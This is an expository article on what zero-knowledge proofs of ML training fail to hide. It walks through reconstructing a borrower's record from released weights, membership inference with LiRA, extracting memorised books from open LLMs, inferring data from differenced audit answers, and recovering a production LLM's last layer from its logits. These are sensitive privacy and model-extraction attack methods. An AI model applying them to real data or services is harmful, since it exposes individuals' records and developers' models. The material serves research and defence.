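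Sharma's proof that the protocol is zero-knowledge relies, for this step, on the commitments being hiding, but a hiding commitment does not conceal a value that the trainer deliberately reveals. One possible repair is to add rows of random numbers that the training calculation ignores. If there were at least as many random rows as revealed sums, the sums would look random.

### Rounding behind a mask

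Rounding needs a different kind of mask. In fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying two numbers doubles the number of digits after the point, so the prover must drop the extra ones. For example, a computer that keeps two digits after the point calculates 1.25 × 0.37 = 0.4625 as 125 × 37 = 4625, then shortens the result to 46, which represents 0.46.

Garg and colleagues do this with a method from secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate with data that none of them can see. The prover simulates such a group, splits each secret into shares among its members, and lets the verifier inspect some members' shares. To shorten a secret number, the group adds a random mask to it and reveals the result.

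With the mask 738,241, the revealed number is 742,866. Its last two digits are 66 and the mask's are 41, so the secret's last two digits are 66 − 41 = 25. The group does this subtraction on shares, so nobody sees the 25. Subtracting 25 from 4625 and dividing by 100 gives shares of 46.

This masking hides the secret only statistically, so the mask has to be much longer than the secret. If it is $\kappa$ bits longer, the error is at most about $2^{-\kappa}$, or about one in a trillion for $\kappa = 40$.

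These small leaks add up over a training run. With 262,144 records of 1,024 columns each, in batches of 1,024 records, the prover must round at least one prediction per record and one weight change per column in every batch, or about 524,000 ($2^{19}$) values in total. The total error could reach $2^{19-40} = 2^{-21}$, about one in two million. To keep it to one in a trillion for the whole run, a designer needs to add 19 bits to every mask.

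The masked numbers must also fit in the proof's number system. Garg and colleagues calculate modulo a 128-bit number, and training in that system takes 11.5 seconds instead of 1, not counting the time for proving.

### A flaw in PLONK

Widely used proof systems can also fail to be zero-knowledge. PLONK, published in 2019, produces proofs of about half a kilobyte and has many applications in cryptocurrencies. Its designers argued only informally that it was zero-knowledge. In *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* (2024), Marek Sefranek tried to write out the simulator and found that the original version did not meet the definition of zero knowledge.

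A PLONK prover encodes its secrets in polynomials and adds random terms to hide them. One of the resulting polynomials, $t$, is too long to commit to in one go, so the prover splits it into three pieces:

$$t(X) = t_1(X) + X^n t_2(X) + X^{2n} t_3(X)$$

The random terms were meant to protect $t$ as a whole, but the prover published a separate commitment to each piece, which gave observers extra information. Sefranek showed that someone with two candidate sets of secrets could tell which one the prover had used. The attack does not recover unknown secrets, but it could confirm a suspicion about a borrower.

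The repair uses two more random numbers, $b$ and $c$. The prover adds $bX^n$ to the first piece and subtracts $b$ from the second, then adds $cX^n$ to the second and subtracts $c$ from the third. These terms cancel when the verifier reassembles $t$, but they make each piece random enough. Sefranek proved that the corrected version is statistically zero-knowledge.

Few developers of training proofs write their own proof system. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, for instance, state that ZkAudit inherits its zero-knowledge property from halo2, a software library. Sefranek attacked PLONK's specification, not halo2, but a similar flaw in halo2 would affect every ZkAudit proof.

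### Proving time

The formal definition of zero knowledge covers the contents of messages, not how long the prover takes to produce them. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson showed in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* (2020) that the time taken to generate a proof in the cryptocurrency Zcash depended on the secret amount of money in the transaction. The software skipped zeros in the amount's binary form to save work, so amounts with more ones took longer.

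Skipping zeros could also undo the lender's padding, because a dummy row would take less time to prove than a real borrower's, and the total time would indicate how many rows are dummies. It would be safer to fill the dummy rows with random entries and turn each one off with a secret switch, as long as the software handles both settings of the switch the same way.

Interactive protocols are more exposed to timing leaks because the regulator can time every reply. With a published proof, observers usually know only roughly when the lender started and finished. The auditor sends challenges during training in the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who list side channels among the problems their analysis does not solve. Software that always takes the same time would prevent timing leaks, but it could not use the shortcuts.

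If the lender rents a cloud server to make the proof, the server's operator may be able to read the secrets from its memory. Zero knowledge protects the lender only from people who see the finished messages.

### How long the secrets last

A lender cannot recall a published proof, so issuing a better one later doesn't help if somebody breaks the cryptography behind it.

A hash commitment with a 256-bit blinding value should keep its contents hidden unless someone finds a serious weakness in the hash function, since even a quantum computer could not try every possible blinding value. The curve-based commitments with an added $rH$ term hide their contents permanently.

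Without that term, a large quantum computer could turn each of Sharma's commitments into a linear equation in the record's entries, modulo a 255-bit prime. A record of ten six-digit entries contains only about 200 bits of information, so the equation would normally have just one plausible solution, which known algorithms could find. This would expose records that are far too varied to guess today.

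The rest of the transcript has to keep its secrets for as long as the commitments do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim only for computational zero knowledge, which may be enough to hide an architecture that will be obsolete within a few years. A borrower's history of missed payments can stay sensitive for decades, so a lender that publishes its proofs has good reason to require statistical zero knowledge.

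## What released weights reveal about the training data

A lender can expose its borrowers by publishing its model, even if the proof transcript leaks nothing. It might release the weights so researchers can check them for bias, or sell a copy to another bank, while keeping the borrowers' records secret. The public-model condition that Garg and colleagues mention then applies. Under this condition, the simulator also receives the weights, so anything they reveal counts as something the verifier already knew.

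Even a perfect proof does not stop an attacker from studying the weights alone. If anything, it helps the attacker a little, because many attacks on weights assume that the developer used certain settings, and a sound proof confirms that it did.

### Recovering one borrower exactly

Suppose the lender trains for one step on the records of two borrowers. Each record gives the borrower's debt in tens of thousands of euros and the number of missed payments. The first record is (1, 0), with the label 1 for a default. The second is (3, 4), with the label 0 for no default. The public specification sets the initial weights to (0, 0), the learning rate to 1 and the batch size to 2.

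With both weights at zero, every weighted sum is 0, and Garg and colleagues' simplified $f$ turns 0 into a probability of ½. The prediction is ½ too low for the first borrower and ½ too high for the second. Multiplying each record by its error and applying the update rule gives

$$w_1 = (0,0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3,4)\Big] = (-0.5,\,-1)$$

The lender publishes these weights. An attacker who knows the first record, perhaps because it is the attacker's own, can now find the second:

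1. Multiplying the published weights by −2 undoes the learning rate and the batch size. The result, (1, 2), is the sum of the two borrowers' contributions.
2. The first borrower contributed (−0.5, 0). Subtracting that leaves (1.5, 2).
3. This remainder is the secret record multiplied by its error, which is ½ if the label is 0 and −½ if it is 1. The record is therefore (3, 4) with label 0, or (−3, −4) with label 1.

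Nobody has a negative number of missed payments, so the attacker knows the second borrower's debt, payment history and outcome.

Many models also have an intercept, an extra column in which every record has a 1. The remainder would then be (0.5, 1.5, 2), and its first number is the error. An error of 0.5 means the label is 0, and dividing the other two numbers by 0.5 gives 3 and 4, so the attacker doesn't need to rule out negative values.

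The subtraction works because the attacker is missing only one record. If both were secret, the attacker would have only the total, (1, 2), which fits infinitely many pairs of borrowers. For example, two borrowers who both repaid, with records (1, 0) and (1, 4), would have produced the same weights.

### Longer runs and larger datasets

The same idea works on a full training run if the attacker knows enough. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the released weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that stops this one also stops attackers who know less.

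For logistic regression, they found a formula that recovers the missing record exactly. It applies when training has reached the weights with the lowest possible loss. The slope of the loss is zero there, so without a penalty on the weights, the contributions of all the records cancel out:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\big(f(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\big) = 0$$

An attacker who knows 262,143 of the lender's 262,144 borrowers can add up their contributions. The missing borrower's contribution must be the negative of that total, and the attacker can again use the intercept to separate the error from the record. A version of the formula covers models trained with a penalty. The attack works equally well whether or not the model overfits (fits its training data much better than new data).

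A real training run may stop before it reaches the minimum, and the leftover slope then makes the attacker's answer less exact. From the proof by Tan and colleagues, which shows that a model is close to the best one, the attacker would learn that this error is small. The proof bounds the slope by a number such as 0.001, far smaller than the contribution of a borrower whose predicted probability is off by 0.3.

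When an attacker is missing many records, exact recovery can be impossible. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives the example of a straight line, which is the same whether it is fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) or to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Nobody can tell from the line which points the developer used. The lender's model has about a thousand weights and its table has 268 million entries, so without outside knowledge an attacker can at best recover some of the totals and averages that determined the weights.

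Neural networks have far more weights, but those weights don't automatically reveal the training data either. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) reports that reconstruction from a trained network depends heavily on what the attacker already knows about the range of the data. Attackers without that knowledge found solutions that satisfied the equations but did not reliably match the real records. Shifting all the data by a secret amount before training also made reconstruction much harder. A lender's records are less protected in this way, since anyone can guess the usual range of incomes and debts.

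### How the public specification helps an attacker

An attacker can learn a lot by training its own models, called shadow models or reference models, in the same way as the lender. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes the usual attack, in which each shadow model has the same architecture and training algorithm as the target. An attacker would have to guess these details if the developer kept them secret, but a typical proof of training publishes them and guarantees that they are right.

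Balle and colleagues used shadow models to reconstruct a training image from the weights of a released image classifier. Their attacker knew every training image except one. It trained thousands of small classifiers, the shadow models, on the known images plus one extra image, which was different each time. It then trained another network to predict the extra image from a classifier's weights. When given the released classifier's weights, this network produced an approximation of the missing image.

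The table shows the average squared error per pixel for handwritten digits and small colour photos. For comparison, the first row gives the error from guessing the most similar image the attacker already had.

| What the attacker had | Digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| The most similar known image | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| All weights, and the starting weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Some layers' weights, and the starting weights | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
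| All weights, but not the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

Reconstruction succeeded only when the starting weights were known. The protocol of Garg and colleagues makes these weights public, and anyone who fine-tunes a public model also reveals them. A good reconstruction did not require knowing the batch order.

#### Checking a guess by retraining

If training is deterministic and the seed is public, the attacker can check a guess by retraining the model. Balle and colleagues describe an attacker who has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates. The attacker trains one model on the known data plus each candidate and checks which model matches the released weights. In the two-borrower example, a wrong guess of (2, 4) would give weights of (−0.25, −1) instead of the released (−0.5, −1).

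The attacker can try many more than two candidates. The borrowers' records in the hashing example had roughly 520,000 possible values. If a training run takes one second, as it did for Garg and colleagues, one computer could try all of them in six days. Retraining can also confirm a guess about a whole dataset, such as that the lender bought a certain credit bureau's file and used it unchanged.

Proofs of training can make this test more reliable, because many of them use fixed-point arithmetic, which usually gives the same result on every machine. Garg and colleagues' protocol is an exception because some of its rounding is random. For example, rounding 1.1 to a whole number gives 2 one time in ten. A retrained model would then only come close to the released one, but that may be enough if the missing borrower changed the weights by more than the rounding did.

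A long secret seed prevents the attacker from repeating the run exactly. But if the verifier supplies the seed to stop the lender from picking a convenient one, the verifier can run the test. To avoid this, the lender could first commit to a random number, the verifier could then send a random number of its own, and the seed would be their sum (with wraparound). This would keep the seed secret from the verifier without letting the lender choose it.

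### Membership inference as a statistical test

Most attackers know neither the seed nor nearly all of the data. They can still try membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues introduced the shadow-model attack in 2017. According to *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025), the attacker in that work trained shadow models on similar data, then trained a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether a record was a member. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues replaced the classifier with a statistical test in their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which caught up to ten times as many members at the same rate of false alarms.

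LiRA compares two explanations for the way the released model treats a record. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the procedure. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, and gives each a score that is higher when the model predicts the record's label more confidently. It fits one bell curve to the scores of each group. With $s$ for the released model's score, it then calculates

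$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density with the given mean and variance. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain woman was one of the lender's past borrowers. Shadow models trained with her record have an average score of 2, and those trained without it have an average score of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The lender's model scores 1.8, which is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as likely if the lender used her record as if it didn't. This is weak evidence, and an attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance she was a borrower should raise that only to about 3%.

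The attacker must choose how high the ratio has to be before it declares the woman a member. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) applies to this attack, implies that no other test catches more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the two curves are accurate. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the score would have to exceed 2.16. With these curves, only 37% of members would score that high, and the woman's 1.8 would fall short.

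A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every target. The attacker estimates how often such a model would score at least 1.8, which here is about 5% of the time.

LiRA needs only the model's outputs, but having the weights allows other tests. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) compared attacks on fine-tuned models. On the PatchCamelyon medical image dataset, an attack that used the weights did better than output-only attacks when there were many training examples per class.

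### Models that see each record about once

Membership inference is much less effective against large language models, because developers typically train them on enormous datasets and use most texts only once or a few times. For years it was unclear whether the attacks failed because the models leaked little or because researchers lacked the compute to train enough shadow models.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well an attack can tell whether a text was in the training data. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the models trained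 on each text once, with the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and was only 0.553 for the largest model.

Repeating the training data made the attack stronger. The AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. In another test, the total amount of training stayed the same but the model saw half as many texts twice each, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. An outsider can usually calculate the number of passes from the public statement of a training proof, and so estimate how vulnerable the model is.

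#### Testing a single document

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment. The researchers repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The official model, trained with the same seed on the same data without these additions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

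For documents that the model saw once, the attack's AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 3.8% of the members. If 2 in 1,000 candidate documents were members, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be false alarms. A refined score raised the detection rate to 8.8%.

These averages combine very different detection rates for different types of document. Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when they set a separate threshold for those posts, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. At the same 1% false-positive rate, detection of papers rose to 41% when the training data contained four copies and 79% when it contained eight, although these figures come from only about 100 pairs each.

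These results don't transfer directly to a lender. A table of borrowers is much smaller than a language model's training data, and the lender may train on it many times. But a logistic regression has few weights in which to store individual details.

#### Testing a whole collection

Evidence that is too weak for one document adds up over many. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A publisher could therefore find out that a developer had used its archive, even if it couldn't prove that any single article was used.

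The number of pairs an attacker needs depends on the quality of the reference model, and the public recipe can help the attacker train a good one. The attack needed 13 pairs with the nearly perfect reference, 14 with a model trained using the official recipe and a different seed, and 87 with the publicly available model from which this training stage started. But the retrained model also used the official data, which a zkPoT keeps secret. An attacker who has only the recipe and some similar data would probably need between 14 and 87 pairs.

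Such a test can also produce false positives if the comparison documents are of a different kind from the documents being tested. Adding thousands of scientific papers to the training data made the model better at predicting scientific papers it had never seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

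Changing a document's format weakens the evidence that a model was trained on it but doesn't remove it. When the model was trained on the LaTeX source of a paper, it improved about a third as much on text taken from the PDF as it did on the source. A bank that suspects a rival of using its customer records might similarly find a trace of them in the rival's published model, even if the rival changed one number in each record to defeat Sharma's exact comparison of commitments.

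### Extracting text from the weights

Extraction is a separate risk from membership inference and goes further, because the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance, but they could not extract any of the texts in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

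Some texts are much more exposed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

Someone with a model's weights can calculate the probability $p$ that it will reproduce a given passage by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each correct token. This takes one pass through the model and doesn't require generating any text. The product is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce a 50-token passage only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%.

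Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 0.6% of passages on average, but it had memorised some books almost completely. In the first Harry Potter book, passages that the model had at least a 50% probability of reproducing covered 43% of the text. Starting from the first few words, the model generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. In *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same training data, such passages covered 0.12% of the text.

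They also tested the method on books published after the model was trained, to check that it does not count lucky guesses as memorization. The only passages above the threshold were standard copyright notices and well-known quotations, which presumably appeared elsewhere in the model's training data.

Popular books and quotations appear in many places online, which probably explains much of the difference. A zero-knowledge proof that Meta had trained the model correctly would not have made the book harder to extract. It would have kept the list of training files secret, but anyone with the weights could still have extracted part of the files' contents.

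### Facts about the dataset as a whole

Weights can also reveal business secrets that don't concern any individual record. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the mixture of data sources used to fine-tune a model. They blended the weights of the original and fine-tuned models in different proportions to imitate the missing stages of training, then looked for the traces each type of data leaves in the weights. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two older language models.

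A competitor may not need the original data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the weights to pick suitable texts from a large public collection. Models fine-tuned on these texts sometimes came close to the released model's performance. A developer that publishes its weights but keeps its dataset secret may therefore be giving away much of the dataset's value.

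### If the weights stay committed

An attacker who has only the transcript of a private-model proof can't carry out any of these attacks. The attacker has no weights from which to subtract a known borrower's contribution, and no scores to compare with those of shadow models.

This protection depends on blinding the commitment to the weights. Suppose the lender publishes a plain hash of its model, and the seed and the rest of the specification are public. An attacker can then guess the dataset, repeat the training, and compare the hash of the result with the published one. If the arithmetic is deterministic, a match confirms every record at once. This attack can work even though the weights may be too complicated to guess directly, because the attacker only has to guess the data. In ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prevent it by adding a random salt to the weights.

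Publishing only part of a model is a poor way to protect its training data. Balle and colleagues' attack still worked with only some of the layers, though less well for photos. Adding noise during training protects the data better but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Keeping the weights secret also doesn't help against attacks that use only a model's answers. When Balle and colleagues gave their attacker a network's raw output scores instead of its weights, it could still reconstruct images. A lender that never publishes its model must still give applicants their scores, and researchers checking the model for bias will have to ask the lender to calculate the answers and prove them.

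## What proved outputs and audit answers reveal

The lender can prove that an applicant's score came from the committed model. It can also prove other facts about the same commitments, such as that the model is 91% accurate on a test set, that it approves men and women at similar rates, or that the training data contain nothing from a certain credit bureau. Balan and colleagues add proofs of unlearning, which show that a developer has removed particular records from a model.

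Each of these proofs hides everything except its output, which zero knowledge does not protect.

### Audit functions

In ZkAudit, an outsider sends the developer a function $F$ to compute on the committed data and weights. The developer publishes the output with a proof that it computed $F$ correctly on the same data and weights as in the training proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated what several audits would cost on rented cloud servers:

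| Audit | What the developer computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | An item's rank in a film recommender, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Censorship, more precise | The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a rights holder's image | $108 |
| Demographics | Summary statistics on the demographics of the same dataset | $108 |
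| Counterfactual | How different inputs or settings would change the film recommender | $8,456 |

The censorship audit takes little computation because it uses random samples, 600 for the rough version and 14,979 for the precise one. For the counterfactual audit, the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs, which takes a lot of computation.

$F$ can be any computation, including one that outputs the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a developer may choose not to take part in such an audit. In that case, the data stay private because the developer read the request and refused it, not because of the cryptography.

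Harmful requests can be hard to spot. Even if a developer answers only questions that call for a single number, $F$ could write the default labels of 50 borrowers as the binary digits of that number. The output would look like a meaningless 15- or 16-digit figure, but anyone could convert it back into the labels. The copyright audit has a similar problem. Someone could submit a patient's photograph, pretend to own the rights, and learn whether a medical model's training data contain a similar picture.

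### Individual predictions and overall scores

To prove an accuracy figure, a developer can publish a separate proof for every test example and let readers count the correct answers. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out that this exposes all the model's outputs on the test set. A competitor could use them to train a copycat model. Readers could also run audits that the developer never planned, such as checking whether a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy does worse on some groups of people. Alternatively, the developer can publish a single proof that checks all the individual proofs and outputs only the final score.

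This second method hides the individual outputs only if the auditor can't choose the test set freely. Suppose the lender proves that its model is right about 910 of 1,000 test cases, and then that it is right about 909 of the 999 that remain when one case is removed. The model must have been right about the removed case. The auditor knows the correct answer for that case, so it now knows the model's answer too.

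Proving predictions is practical for a lender's model but not for large ones. With South and colleagues' software, a proof for a simple regression model took 0.1 seconds, while a language model with only 250,000 parameters needed 46 minutes per proof and a separate proof for each token it generated. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. It attributes this to the state of the engineering, since the overhead still rules out the largest models. South and colleagues suggest giving customers their answers immediately and proving them later, or only when a customer challenges one.

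### The loss on a chosen text

An auditor of a language model may not need a proof for each token. In zkLLMPoT, the evaluation protocol by Liang and colleagues, one proof covers the model's performance on a whole text:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, which is a formula that turns the model's outputs into one number, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer fixes the equations for the proof and commits to the weights.
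3. The auditor chooses some texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts, calculates the number $v$, and commits to it and to the intermediate values of every layer.
5. Working from the last layer back to the first, the developer proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. The auditor accepts if every check succeeds and $v$ is in the acceptable range.

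The default objective is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text:

$$v = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{everything before } x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $m_i$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. For a text of 512 tokens, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues got these figures by adding up the times for the individual operations. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer can reuse that commitment in later audits.

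One listed objective is the loss on a single text, used as a membership check. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. The protocol therefore performs membership inference by design, and gives the auditor a score that outsiders normally couldn't calculate without access to the model. The score is also more trustworthy than one from an online service, because the developer can't secretly use a different model to produce it.

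The same number measures memorisation. If the formula counts only the last 50 tokens of a 100-token passage, then $e^{-v}$ is the probability that Cooper and colleagues calculated when they tested open models for memorised books. A model with a loss of 5 has a 0.7% chance of completing the passage word for word, and one with a loss of 40 has practically none. Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 0.1% corresponds to a loss of about 6.9, so a publisher could find out whether a secret model has memorised a passage by asking whether the loss is below 6.9, without the developer having to reveal the loss itself.

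Liang and colleagues don't make clear whether the auditor learns the exact value $v$ or only whether it lies in the range. The developer sends only a commitment to $v$, and proving that $v$ lies in the range would be enough for the last step. But elsewhere they treat $v$ as public and write that the auditor is entitled to it. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, while an exact loss can easily reveal 20.

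This advantage disappears if the auditor can repeat the question with different ranges. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 200. The auditor can ask whether it is below 100, then whether it is below 50 or 150, depending on the first answer. After ten such questions, the auditor has narrowed the loss to an interval about 0.2 wide.

### Subtracting one answer from another

Suppose the lender proves that the mean income of its 1,000 borrowers is €52,000. One borrower then demands that the lender delete her data, and the lender proves that the mean for the remaining 999 is €51,950. Anyone can calculate her income from the two totals:

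$$1{,}000 \times 52{,}000 - 999 \times 51{,}950 = 101{,}950$$

The proofs even help the attacker, who can be sure that both means are correct.

Fairness figures are open to the same attack. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers a bank whose developers are not allowed to see applicants' race or gender. A compliance team has that information and tells the developers the difference between the groups' approval rates. To find out one person's gender, the developers could submit a model that approves only that person. With 600 men and 400 women in the test data, the men's approval rate minus the women's is 1/600 if the person is a man and −1/400 if the person is a woman.

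The developers can learn a person's group from two ordinary models that differ only in their decision about that person, by subtracting one model's gap from the other's. This gives them the same information as a model that approves only that person, which would look suspicious. With about as many models as people, they can work out everyone's group. If one group is much smaller than the other, they need far fewer models.

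If the lender publishes a proved fairness gap for every new version of its model, its developers can use the gaps to infer the attributes they are not supposed to see, because they know all the predictions behind each gap. A zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this inference.

### Reconstructing a whole column

Exact answers can reveal more records than there are questions. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four secret values, each 0 or 1. Suppose they are the default labels of four borrowers, and the lender proves three totals:

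$$w + x + y = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1$$

The last two equations show that $x$ and $y$ are equal. If both were 1, the first total would be at least 2, so both are 0. So $w$ and $z$ are 1, and the three answers have revealed all four labels.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that small errors in the answers don't prevent this kind of attack. To reconstruct a column of $n$ zeros and ones, their attacker asks for the totals of many random subsets, then looks for any column that roughly fits all the answers. A column that is wrong about many borrowers gives a noticeably wrong total for some of the subsets, so any column that fits must be close to the true one. According to Choromanski and Malkin, who extended the attack, it works as long as the errors grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, whatever form they take. For 10,000 borrowers, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so errors of two or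 three defaults per answer would give little protection.

According to Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, protecting privacy requires either that the number of questions grow more slowly than the database or that the answers contain so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. A proved total normally contains no error, so an attacker with $n$ independent totals can find the whole column by solving linear equations.

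### Copying a model from its predictions

Predictions can reveal the weights as well as the data. The lender's one-weight model had a weight of −0.365 after its training step. For an applicant whose entry is 0.5, the simplified $f$ gives a default probability of ½ − 0.365 × 0.5 = 0.3175. An applicant who receives this probability can recover the weight by subtracting ½ and dividing the result by 0.5.

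A model with 1,024 columns and an intercept has 1,025 unknown weights, so 1,025 suitably varied applications are enough to recover them, provided the scores are precise and stay on the sloping part of $f$. Anyone who collects these scores can then carry out every attack that publishing the model would have allowed.

#### The last layer of a language model

Large language models have far too many weights for this method, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of several commercial ones. That layer turns a list of $h$ hidden numbers into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than $h$. Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and at most 8,192 hidden numbers.

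The logits therefore can't vary independently. Imagine a model with two hidden numbers, $a$ and $b$, and three tokens with logits $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The third logit is the sum of the other two on every prompt, so an attacker can tell that there are only two hidden numbers. For a real model, the attacker collects a list of logits for each of more than $h$ prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent. That count is the hidden dimension $h$, which indicates the model's width. The same data also give the weights of the last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

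OpenAI's service showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but customers could raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues could read all the logits by raising four tokens at a time into the top five. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, for $1 and $2. Extracting the complete last layers cost $4 and $12. They also recovered the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

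A proof whose public output includes all the logits would save the attacker this trouble. Someone with enough logits could learn the network's width even with Evalyn, which hides a network's architecture.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes an attack on a block in the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, but the attacker has to query that block in isolation and read its outputs at 64-bit precision. Probabilities normally determine a model's logits only up to a constant shared by all tokens, but *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) uses rounding in floating-point addition to recover that constant too. Fixed-point addition is exact, so this leak should not affect most proof systems.

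### Coarse answers and query budgets

Rounding protects some answers well. If the lender had rounded its two mean incomes to the nearest euro, an attacker could still have calculated the deleted borrower's income to within about €1,000. Rounding to the nearest €100 would have increased the possible error to about €100,000, making the result useless. A minimum group size would not have helped, since groups of 1,000 and 999 borrowers would both pass.

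Coarse answers mostly increase the number of questions an attacker must ask to copy a model. Suppose the lender tells applicants only whether it approves them. An attacker can vary one entry in a made-up application until the decision flips, and 20 attempts are enough to find the turning point to within a millionth of the entry's range. Each turning point gives one equation in the weights, so copying the 1,024-column model takes about 20,000 applications instead of 1,025. Carlini and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. When the service showed only the most likely token, they needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, as long as they could still adjust the logits.

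Neural networks that reveal only a label are harder to copy. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) presents an attack on such networks, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether these attacks remain feasible as networks grow.

A developer can also limit the number of queries, but attackers can share answers or open several accounts, so the limit has to cover all users' queries combined. Carlini and colleagues note that enforcing it would mean tracking every user's queries, which creates privacy risks. They add that a limit based on the model's hidden dimension would reveal that dimension. If proofs are published, attackers can easily pool the answers because everyone can see them.

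The money and time needed for proofs also limit how much audits and proved outputs can reveal, at least for now. At $108 each, 1,020 audits of ZkAudit's 1,020 images would cost about $110,000. To recover part of the last layer of a model with 2,048 hidden numbers, an attacker needs more than 4 million logits. If zkLLMPoT took 50 seconds to prove each one, that would take over six and a half years. But an auditor who is free to choose the objective could pack a dozen logits into one output and finish in about seven months. Faster proof systems will weaken this protection further.

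### Refusals

A developer that answers some questions and refuses others can give away the answers it withholds. Shmatikov gives an example from Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the database's gatekeeper refuses because the answer would reveal one of the numbers. Given the sum, the largest number reveals the others only if it is 5, because then all three must be 5. The user can therefore infer all three numbers from the refusal.

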